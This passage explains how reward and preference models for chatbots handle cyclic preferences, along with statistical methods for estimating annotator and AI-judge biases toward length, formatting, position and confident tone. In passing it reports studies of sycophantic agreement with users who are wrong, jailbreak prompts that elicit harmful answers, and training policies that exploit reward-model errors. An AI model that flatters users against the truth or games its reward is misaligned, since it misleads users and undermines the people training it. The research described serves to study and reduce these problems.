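If v is 1 for every response, this is u_i − u_j, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If v can vary, we can draw each response as an arrow on a plane, and a response beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, reproduce the cycle of the three annotators. Longer lists of numbers for each response can represent any pattern of log-odds. The model processes each response once, as a reward model does, and the remaining arithmetic takes little computation. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the result, so their order doesn't affect the predicted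 preference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. It got 100% of the pairs right, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63%. The researchers describe the Bradley-Terry results as little better than guessing, but no single set of scores could get more than 67% right, because it must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong.

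On RewardBench, the general model beat a Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 points when both used a language model with 2 billion parameters, and by 1.3 points with 8 billion. These gains may have little to do with cycles, which the benchmark doesn't test. The researchers also tried several list lengths and reported the gain for the best one.

They then used both kinds of model to train chatbots, and an AI judge compared the chatbots' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. In one experiment with the larger models, the chatbot trained with the general preference model had a win rate of 41.5% after three rounds of training, compared with 38.6% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry scores. Its answers were also longer, averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry chatbot was ahead, by 40.4% to 39.0%. The same reversal appeared in all four third-round comparisons,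 so the general model may have encouraged longer answers more than better ones.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors training for drift and adjusts the weight of each dimension to discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of the preferences that single scores can represent from the cyclic part.

### Training a policy without a best response

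If preferences form a cycle, a policy can't simply aim for the best response, because every response loses to another one. Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

With the three annotators, a policy that always writes A loses 67% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each response a third of the time breaks even against every opponent, so it is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

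*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a Nash policy treats a divided population better than a policy that maximises a single score. Suppose 34% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, while 33% rank them B, C, A and 33% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Bradley-Terry score, only 0.013 above B's, so a policy that maximises the score always writes A, and a small change in the population could switch it to B. The Nash policy writes A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%, and these shares change only gradually as the population does. The contrast depends on leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that writes all three equally often, ordinary training would also produce a nearly even mix, because the scores are so close.

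Mixing doesn't make people happier on average here. If the chatbot always writes A, the three groups get their first, last and second choices. If it mixes evenly, everyone gets each of their choices a third of the time. The mix is fairer, but the chatbot still has no information about which group a user belongs to.

Nash learning does solve Xing's example. A wins a majority against both B and C, so without a penalty the Nash policy always produces A, which is the best response. Nash learning doesn't help in the Pell Grant example, where the policy produces the response that 80% prefer, however much the others would gain from a different one. As Xing points out, a preference model also can't recover a difference that annotators never noticed, because it learns only from their choices.

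During training, the policy generates one response, an opponent generates another, and the reward is the preference model's predicted probability that the first wins. The opponent can be a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. With the usual penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium, and a simplified version of the algorithm provably reaches it. The method requires a second response at each training step and a pairwise model to compare the two, and sampling from the mixture is difficult for large language models.

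The researchers tested this on summaries of online posts, with an AI judge. The best version beat a conventionally trained policy 60% of the time, but versions that gave the starting model more than half the weight in the mixture lost. The paper says the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, because the two relied on different learned models.

### Improving a response step by step

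Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a method without an opponent. The chatbot starts with one response, x, and replaces it with another, y, with a probability proportional to

starting model's probability of y × exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger when people tend to prefer y to x. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The chance of seeing each response settles down to fixed values, and it does so faster when the cyclic part of U is small.

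The method can use a cycle to help a user find a favourite. Koriyama and Liang consider three annotators like those above. Suppose a user wants A and keeps asking until it appears. If the chatbot writes A, B and C equally often, the user needs three attempts on average. If it instead always moves to the response that beats the current one, it goes from C to B to A, so the user needs one, two or three attempts depending on the start, an average of two. This second policy is an extreme setting. With the paper's U for this example (the share of annotators who prefer y, minus one half) and no extra weight on it, the average only falls from three to about 2.97.

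Unlike Nash learning, the chain requires no repeated optimisation, but it needs a way to sample a new response given the current one. Koriyama and Liang's paper is mainly theoretical, and they leave building such a sampler for large models to future work.

### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a separate judgement of each response but replace its score with a distribution, which shows how much the score may vary with the hidden context. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

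Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A large s marks a response that people or criteria disagree about, and unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it need not shrink as the data grow.

This version still can't represent a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The researchers' other version, which gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, can represent one. For example, if response A has possible scores of 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7, and each response is equally likely to get any of its three scores, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

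The distributions are useful for spotting conflict and avoiding risk. The researchers trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, without labelling which type each judgement was. In the version using means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure correctly indicated that the combined data was missing information.

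The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The model with fixed scores did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked responses by a low estimate, one that the score would fall below only 1% of the time. By this estimate, a response with a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 counts as −5.0, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as −0.2, so the second ranks higher.

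The improvement came from ranking by the worst case. When ranked by average scores instead, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, worse than the ordinary model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the worst case also penalises harmless responses that divide opinion.

### Why one score may be enough

The alternatives require more resources and don't always help, so a developer needs a reason to think that the cyclic part is large before using them. Koriyama and Liang prove that when it is small, their chain and Nash learning give nearly the same policy, and that both are close to ordinary training on a single score, which is each response's average advantage over the starting model's responses. The first step of either method approximately reproduces ordinary training, and the second includes most of the correction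 for cycles.

When data are scarce, a model whose assumptions are false can still predict better than a more flexible one. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that records of real games violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, but that Elo ratings still predicted results well, and that how well each method did depended heavily on how sparse the data were. Preference data are usually even sparser. Most pairs are judged only once, and often there is no third response that could complete a cycle.

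## Estimating annotator biases from ratings and from comparisons

Reward models learn annotators' biases along with their views about quality, so developers want to measure how much length, formatting or a confident tone sways people's judgements. They usually do this with a regression, which estimates how much a judgement changes when a feature of the response changes. The estimate can depend heavily on whether the judgements are ratings or comparisons.

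Suppose a severe annotator rates two short responses 2, and a lenient annotator rates two long responses 4. A regression of the ratings on length gives long responses a 2-point bonus, but the whole difference could come from the annotators' differing severity. Neither annotator rated both short and long responses, so neither one's ratings contain evidence of a preference for length.

If the severe annotator also gives a long response a 2 and the lenient one gives a short response a 4, long responses average 3.3 and short ones 2.7, so the regression still estimates a length effect of about 0.7 points. But each annotator gave long and short responses the same rating, so comparing ratings within each annotator gives an effect of zero.

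### What cancels in a comparison

The earlier model of annotators' impressions, with offset a_i and slope b_i, shows why the contrasts do better. Let annotator i's impression of response j to prompt x be

a_i + d_x + b_i · (q_j + γ · f_j) + e_ij

The prompt term d_x raises or lowers the impression of every response to the prompt, for example because the question is hard. The feature f_j could be length in hundreds of words, and γ is how much extra quality one unit of the feature is worth to annotators. When an annotator compares response A, shown first, with response B, the difference is

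b_i · [(q_A − q_B) + γ · (f_A − f_B)] + δ + (e_iA − e_iB)

The offset and the prompt term cancel when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. Removing the prompt term helps because hard questions often need long answers and may get low ratings. A regression on raw ratings could then estimate a negative effect of length even when annotators prefer longer answers.

The slope doesn't cancel, so if γ is 0.5, one extra unit of the feature moves the impression by 0.5 for an annotator with a slope of 1, but by 0.25 for one with a slope of 0.5. Because the slope multiplies quality by the same amount, both annotators would still trade two units of the feature for one unit of quality. Annotators may also differ in γ, in which case a single estimate averages over people who like long responses and people who don't.

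The term δ is the position effect, which a comparison adds because one response has to come first.

Defenders of ratings have a good reply to this argument. They can include a term for each annotator and each prompt in the regression:

rating = annotator term + prompt term + γ · feature + noise

In the example with six ratings, the annotator terms account for the difference in severity, and the estimated length effect is zero. If annotators rate both responses to a prompt, a researcher can include a separate term for every combination of annotator and prompt. The regression then gives the same estimate as regressing the difference between the two responses' ratings on the difference between their features.

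The terms don't help when the feature never varies within an annotator's ratings, as in the example with four. Comparisons make this problem less likely because the same annotator judges two responses each time. Ratings also depend on the spacing of the scale, and an annotator's severity may drift between ratings. But most of the advantage of comparisons comes from having the same annotator judge both responses, which a well-designed set of ratings can also do.

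The format may also change the bias itself. Bansal and colleagues asked people to rate two responses side by side and worked out which one won. For 58% of 500 pairs, the result disagreed with separate ratings of the same responses. Some of this disagreement is noise, but the researchers think people attend to different qualities when they see both responses. For AI judges, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparisons amplify small differences in tone and style. A length effect could therefore be larger in comparisons than in ratings even if a researcher estimated both perfectly.

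### Adding features and position to the Bradley-Terry model

If we ignore differences in slope and assume logistic noise, the formula for a comparison becomes an extended Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing the first response = score gap + γ · (feature difference) + δ

Both differences are the first response's value minus the second's. With γ = 0.5 and no position effect, annotators choosing between two equally good responses pick the one with one more unit of the feature 62% of the time. The table adds a position effect of 0.2 in favour of the first response.

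| Score gap | Feature difference | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 0 | −1 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 55% |

In the last row, the first response is better by one unit, but the second has two more units of the feature, which cancels the advantage.

Statisticians have included position in pairwise comparison models for decades. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on AI judges, traces the idea to Davidson and Beaver (1977). *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that researchers need to show the same items in both orders to estimate the position effect. Suppose annotators choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds in favour of A are 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, is the score gap between A and B, and half their difference, 0.22, is the position effect. If A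 always came first, researchers could not separate the two.

Leaving a large position effect out of the model can make a judge look insensitive to quality. In a simulation in *OSCAR* (2026), a position effect of 4 lowered the estimated sensitivity to 0.08, when the true value was 1. A judge with an effect this large picks the first of two equally good responses 98% of the time, so quality rarely decides the result.

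Bias toward features such as length is harder to estimate than position bias because a response's length doesn't change when it moves to the other side of the screen. If every response had its own freely estimated score, researchers could lower γ and raise the scores of all long responses to compensate without changing any prediction. Many therefore give one score to each chatbot, whose responses vary in length from prompt to prompt. Others replace the scores with features that stand in for quality, such as truthfulness.

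As in reward-model training, researchers can estimate the effect of a feature only if it differs within pairs. They can't estimate the effect of the topic, the language of the question or the annotator's age, because these are the same for both responses. They can still test whether one of these changes the effect of a feature that does differ. For example, to test whether annotators care more about length in medical answers, researchers can add a feature to the model that equals the length difference for medical prompts and 0 for others.

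### Errors that annotators overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of annotator biases, used ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained any of ten types of error. Using two groups was sensible because looking for specific errors changed how people rated overall quality.

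The researchers then used lasso regression, which sets weak effects to exactly zero, to predict each response's average rating from its errors. Six of the ten types of error lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects. The other four types occurred in under 1% of responses, too rarely to tell much about them.

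Annotators may have cared little about factual errors or may not have noticed them, and a second experiment supports the latter explanation. Hosking and colleagues told language models to write in different styles, without showing these instructions to the annotators, and then checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses with factual errors, excluding refusals.

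| Instruction to the language model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found the most errors there. The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter. Still, the gap between the two groups grew from about 5 points to 22, which is hard to explain without a bias towards confident writing. The same failure probably affected the regression. If crowdworkers missed most factual errors, their unreliable error labels would make factual errors seem to matter less than they did.

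Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that annotators rewarded assertiveness, because they may also have perceived good responses as more assertive. In a related test, crowdworkers rated responses to the wrong prompt as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of individual qualities.

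### Agreement with the user

Comparisons can reveal subtler biases if researchers can label the responses' features. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including whether they were truthful, polite, authoritative or in agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature became +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of it.

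They then fitted

log-odds of choosing the first response = α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + … + α_23 φ_23

where φ_k is the value for feature k and α_k is its effect. A prior pulled the effects towards zero unless the data supported them. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen. Anthropic's reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so 23 labelled features captured nearly as much about people's choices as a very large neural network.

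No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, or about 0.24 in log-odds. Agreement with the user was among the strongest features, and remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed other features from the model, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked first. Other things being equal, annotators also preferred truthful responses. They therefore favoured both truthfulness and agreement with the user, which conflict when the user is wrong.

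The formula has no term for position, and none of the 23 features measures length directly, so features such as "informative" may partly reflect length. GPT-4 may also have judged each response as a whole, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done, and labelled the one it preferred as more truthful. The researchers checked labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2.

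In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions, such as that sugar makes children hyperactive, and showed crowdworkers a helpful correction alongside a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

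These results from 2023 show that such biases existed in the preference data of the time. The biases may be larger or smaller for current chatbots, whose errors can be harder to spot.

### Length and formatting in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena brought the extended Bradley-Terry model into wide use. Its operators at the research group LMSYS wanted to know whether some chatbots ranked highly because they wrote long, heavily formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they introduced style control, which gives each chatbot a score and adds four features of its responses: length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the feature is

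(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which they then put on a standard scale. Dividing by the total makes a difference of 20 tokens count for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens, where the ratio is 0.33, than between responses of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a response that was longer by one standard deviation won about 56% of the time, all else being equal. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long responses tend to contain more lists. Style control lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

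LMSYS also warned that long responses may be better for reasons the model leaves out. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more accurate. Style control would then remove some of the effect of real quality along with the bias.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the same group (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested style control on an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They deliberately varied the style by giving one Llama model different instructions, then scored its answers on Arena-Hard with and without style control.

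| Instruction to the Llama model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the ordinary score by 9 points but lowered the controlled score by about 2, so style control removed the advantage. Asking for more formatting hardly changed the ordinary score but lowered the controlled score by nearly 7 points. The instruction may have made the answers worse in some other way, or style control may have overcorrected, since a model with one coefficient per feature could penalize a chatbot too much if it uses formatting unusually heavily.

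A single coefficient can also hide effects that depend on the prompt. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the features and used a language model to classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

### What French voters preferred

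*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows how much a bias estimate depends on what else is in the model. The researchers analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They left out ties and measured only the text that users had seen when they voted. They found no position effect, as the first chatbot won 49.94% of the votes.

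The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when a response had one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. All the models include a score for each of 116 chatbots. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
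| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The model splits the credit for winning among features that usually appear together, so each estimate tends to fall as more of them are included. Neither the largest nor the smallest figure for bold text is its true effect. Even the 11% figure is modest, since it raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The effect of length was 8.3%, and variety of vocabulary had the largest positive effect, at 16.8%. The researchers measured variety within blocks of 50 words, which made it nearly unrelated to total length. They don't interpret this measure as richness of language, because technical terms could also raise it.

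The chatbot scores control for differences between chatbots, just as the annotator terms in a regression on ratings control for differences between annotators. Without the chatbot scores, the estimate for bold text in the full model was 29.1% instead of 11.0%, and the estimate for vocabulary was 32.3% instead of 16.8%. Chatbots that use more bold text win more often partly for other reasons, as the long responses in the opening example had higher ratings because a lenient annotator had rated them.

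The effect of formatting may depend on the topic. Bold text had an estimated effect of 63.7% on questions about politics and 15.0% on questions about education, though estimates for smaller topics were imprecise. Bold text also seemed to matter less in longer conversations. In the full model, its effect was 15.8% when users voted after one message and 3.1% when they voted after several. Users who read more may care less about presentation, but users also chose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups of votes could differ in other ways.

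Correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. To see whether the new ranking reflected ability better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 chatbots on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 for the ranking corrected for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully corrected ranking. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. These results don't support the idea that the corrections removed only bias, but they don't show that the corrections were wrong either, since users may value qualities that benchmarks don't measure. The researchers recommend publishing the original and corrected rankings side by side.

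Changing a feature on purpose gives stronger evidence of its effect than correcting for it afterwards. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators usually preferred outputs designed to be better, but these were also longer. The researchers rewrote the worse outputs to be the longer ones and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage over chance. They don't call all of this bias, since a good answer may need more words.

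Newer leaderboards still use the extended model. *DSArena* (2026) uses it to rank AI systems for data analysis, adding a position term and features of the reports those systems write.

### Finding features automatically

In all these studies, researchers can only estimate biases they have thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead showed a language model pairs of responses with the annotator's choice and asked for rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". They merged similar rules, tested how well each one predicted the choices and kept the best. To test the method, they applied it to a dataset of human comparisons with the choices reversed. Given the resulting rules, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in new data, compared with 34% without them. A rule that predicts choices may still not be the annotators'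 reason for making them.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, add a statistical model to this kind of search. An AI judge reads two items and names the features on which they differ and which item has more of each. Another language model groups similar descriptions, so that "cites evidence" and "gives sources" might become one feature. Each item then gets a score on each feature. If Δ is the gap between two items' scores on a feature, then

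chance that the judge mentions the feature = σ(log(e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) + c)

chance that it names the first item, if it mentions the feature = σ(Δ + δ)

Here c measures how readily the judge mentions the feature, and δ is the position effect. When c is −2, the judge mentions the feature 21% of the time if the items are equal and 50% of the time if the gap is 2. Not mentioning the feature is therefore evidence that the items are similar. If there is no position effect and the gap is 2, a judge that mentions the feature names the right item 88% of the time. The researchers discard features whose scores are too uncertain.

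In a test on 200 artificial job applications with 16 planted relevant features, such as years of experience, the method found all 16, while a language model that read all the applications at once found 13. The method cost $3.45 and the simpler approach cost $0.26, but spending about $3.45 on repeated scoring didn't help the simpler approach find the missing three.

The researchers then applied the method to a Reddit forum where users mark replies that changed their minds. From 300 exchanges, it identified 29 features, including concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. These features correctly predicted which of two replies had persuaded the user in 62.6% of pairs, compared with 63.8% for a set of 3,205 features from earlier research and 59.3% for length alone. With 800 test pairs, these differences could be due to chance, but 29 named features are much easier to inspect than thousands.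 Neither test used people's choices between chatbot responses, and the method can't find a feature that sways people if it never appears in the AI judge's output.

Features can also come from a language model's internal activity. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) break this activity into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, then test which ones differ between chosen and rejected responses. They treat the results as hypotheses about what a model might learn from the data, because a component can differ between the two groups just by being correlated with what annotators actually preferred.

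## When bias estimates from comparisons are wrong

A regression on comparisons always returns an estimate of the effect of length or position, usually with a standard error. The standard error covers only sampling noise, so it can be small even when the estimate is far off. The estimate can be wrong because all annotators share a bias, because a feature such as length is correlated with quality, or because the model omits position or assumes the wrong kind of noise.

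### A bias that every annotator shares

A taste that all annotators share can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, as in the earlier example of the familiar layout. Xing's model, in which the log-odds of a choice equal a default plus attention times the true gap in quality, shows when such a taste changes the order. Suppose attention is the same number β for every pair, and each response i has an appeal b_i unrelated to its quality. The default for a pair is then b_i − b_j. If R*_i is the true quality of response i, the log-odds are

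(βR*_i + b_i) − (βR*_j + b_j)

This is a difference between two single scores, so the fitted scores are

r_i = βR*_i + b_i

The table shows an example in which β is 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Appeal of layout | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B ranks above A, and 57% of annotators choose B over A. Xing's cycle test detects no problem, because the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to −0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0. Testing on new judgements from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the problem either, since their taste in layouts would be the same.

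The mild preference for a familiar layout reverses the order only when annotators skim, because attention (β) multiplies quality but not the appeal of the layout. If β were 1, A would score 2.0 and B 1.8, which is the correct order.

If attention and defaults can also differ from pair to pair, the choices reveal much less. Xing proves that for any true qualities and attention values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. The required default for each pair is its log-odds minus attention times the true quality gap. For example, if 73% of annotators choose A over B, the log-odds are about 1, and all the explanations in this table fit equally well.

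| Explanation | True gap, A minus B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better and annotators notice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The two are equally good, but A looks more familiar | 0 | Any | 1 |
| B is better, but A looks more familiar | −2 | 0.5 | 2 |

If we assume there are no defaults, we can rule out the last two rows but not the second. Any set of qualities that ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair would still fit, because attention can account for the remaining difference. We could then infer from the choices which response in each pair is better, but not by how much.

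More judgements or a larger reward model can't solve this, because each choice depends only on the sum of the default and the attended gap. The proof allows attention and the default to differ for every pair, which is probably more freedom than is needed to describe real annotators. A researcher who can justify a restriction, such as equal attention across similar prompts, can recover some of the missing information, but that justification requires evidence beyond the choices themselves.

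### When longer responses are also better

Length is easy to measure, but its effect is hard to subtract because long responses often contain more content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. They used the same version of GPT-4 to judge the responses and to generate the references.

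One proposed explanation is that a response wins because of its desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. Repeating GPT-4's response three times in a row made it much longer without adding anything new, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its win rate, so the judge did not simply reward extra words. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* similarly reports that AI judges penalised obvious filler, but GPT-4o-mini always preferred a version with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no facts. A length coefficient may therefore measure a preference for real substance, the appearance of substance, or both.

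Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge the responses and compared these judgments with a length-controlled win rate, which removes the part of the win rate that a regression attributes to length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, people | Win rate, AI judge | AI judge with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Give more detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
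| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Length control widened the gap between the AI judge's results and people's in every row. In the last row, the length-controlled results placed responses that people clearly liked slightly below GPT-4's ordinary responses.

People may be biased towards length too, in which case their agreement with the raw win rate would prove little. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write references in five length ranges, and compared each response with a reference in its own range. People still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical responses 58.9% of the time, so length control had removed an advantage that these responses kept even against references of similar length. But their advantage over an even split had shrunk from 16.7 points to 8.9, so length, or the information that came with it, seems to explain almost half of the original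 advantage. The 8.9 points could be an overestimate, because GPT-4 may write worse when it has to hit a word count.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. Hu and colleagues ran ten of them on GPT-4's responses, and all ten gave the detailed responses the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A bias towards length could explain this, but so could the detailed responses being more useful.

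### When the prior chooses the estimate

The problem gets worse when every response has its own freely estimated score. As the previous section explained, a researcher can then lower the length effect and raise the scores of long responses without changing any prediction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests this on 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges. The researchers varied the length effect over a range of two units and refitted the scores each time. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

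Statistical software can still return an estimate if the researcher adds a prior that favours small scores and small effects. The prior then decides how to divide the credit:

estimated length effect = Cov(s, x) / (Var(x) + k)

Here, s is an item's score before correction, x is its length, Cov is their covariance, Var is the variance of length, and k is a small constant that depends on the priors. Suppose 15 items are long (x = 1), 15 are short (x = 0), and the long ones score 1 point higher on average. With the paper's usual priors, the estimated length effect is 0.99. The model treats almost the whole difference as bias, even if better content accounts for 0.6 points of it.

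A correction of this kind works well if length is unrelated to quality. The researchers created such a case using true and false statements about the Moon. They defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and added empty elaboration to half the answers at random. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model found 50% of the five best answers, and the corrected model found 82%.

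Correcting for length can do harm where length and quality are correlated. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the model found 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is less convincing because GPT-4's ranking may favour long answers.

LLMBar gives a more favourable result. Parts of this benchmark contain worse answers designed to look attractive, and on one part a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. But the correction was fitted to human labels, which supplied the information that comparisons alone lack.

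In simulations, correcting for length bias helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and became harmful once the correlation reached a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. The threshold depended mostly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of items. A developer can't look up a safe value, and can't calculate the correlation without knowing the items' true qualities.

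A reward model that takes the text as input has the same problem, because the network can learn to compute the word count from the text. If a developer adds a separate length term, training can divide the effect of length between that term and the network in any proportion.

### A position effect that the model leaves out

Many evaluators show an AI judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of coming first, but *OSCAR* shows that averaging can also make the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is.

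Let b be the judge's slope, which measures its sensitivity, let q be the quality gap between two responses, and let δ be the position effect in favour of the first. The better response wins with probability σ(bq + δ) when it comes first and σ(bq − δ) when it comes second. The average is

m(q) = [σ(bq + δ) + σ(bq − δ)] / 2

When the responses are equally good, m is 50%, as it should be. The error appears when we ask how fast m rises with the gap. The logistic function is steepest at a probability of 50%, where its slope is 1/4. At a probability of p, its slope is p(1 − p). If p = σ(δ) is the chance that the judge picks the first of two equal responses, both terms in m start to rise at a rate of b · p(1 − p), whereas an unbiased judge's curve would rise at b/4. The ratio of the two is

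apparent sensitivity / true sensitivity = 4p(1 − p) = 1 − D²

where D = p − (1 − p) is the judge's net preference for the first position.

| Chance of picking the first of two equal responses | D | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% of the true value |
| 70% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

The factor is exact for the slope at equal quality but approximate for a sensitivity fitted to responses that differ in quality. Suppose bq is 0.5 and the judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time. The better response wins 93.7% of the time when first and 15.5% when second. The average is 54.6%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.18 instead of 0.5. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders, 2.70 and −1.70, gives the correct 0.5. Averaging probabilities or single verdicts before fitting the model causes the error, and a model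 with a position term avoids it.

Unbalanced orders can make the error larger. When the orders are balanced, a judge with a position effect of 1 appears roughly 79% as sensitive as it really is. If the better response comes first only 40% of the time, the figure drops to about 53%.

The researchers tested the factor 1 − D² on 18 AI judges that had compared responses to 990 questions. They estimated position effects and chatbot scores on 594 questions, then estimated each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the position effect. For the 15 judges with a usable ratio, the estimate without the position effect divided by the estimate with it was close to 1 − D². The logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher than predicted. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the model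 included position.

The close match confirms that the approximation works at realistic gap sizes, but not that the adjusted sensitivities are the true ones. If the orders are balanced and the gaps are small, both versions of the model have to match the same total in the data, so the ratio of their sensitivities is near 1 − D² whatever the judges chose. The adjustment also doesn't work for every judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of judgements on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity remained zero after the adjustment.

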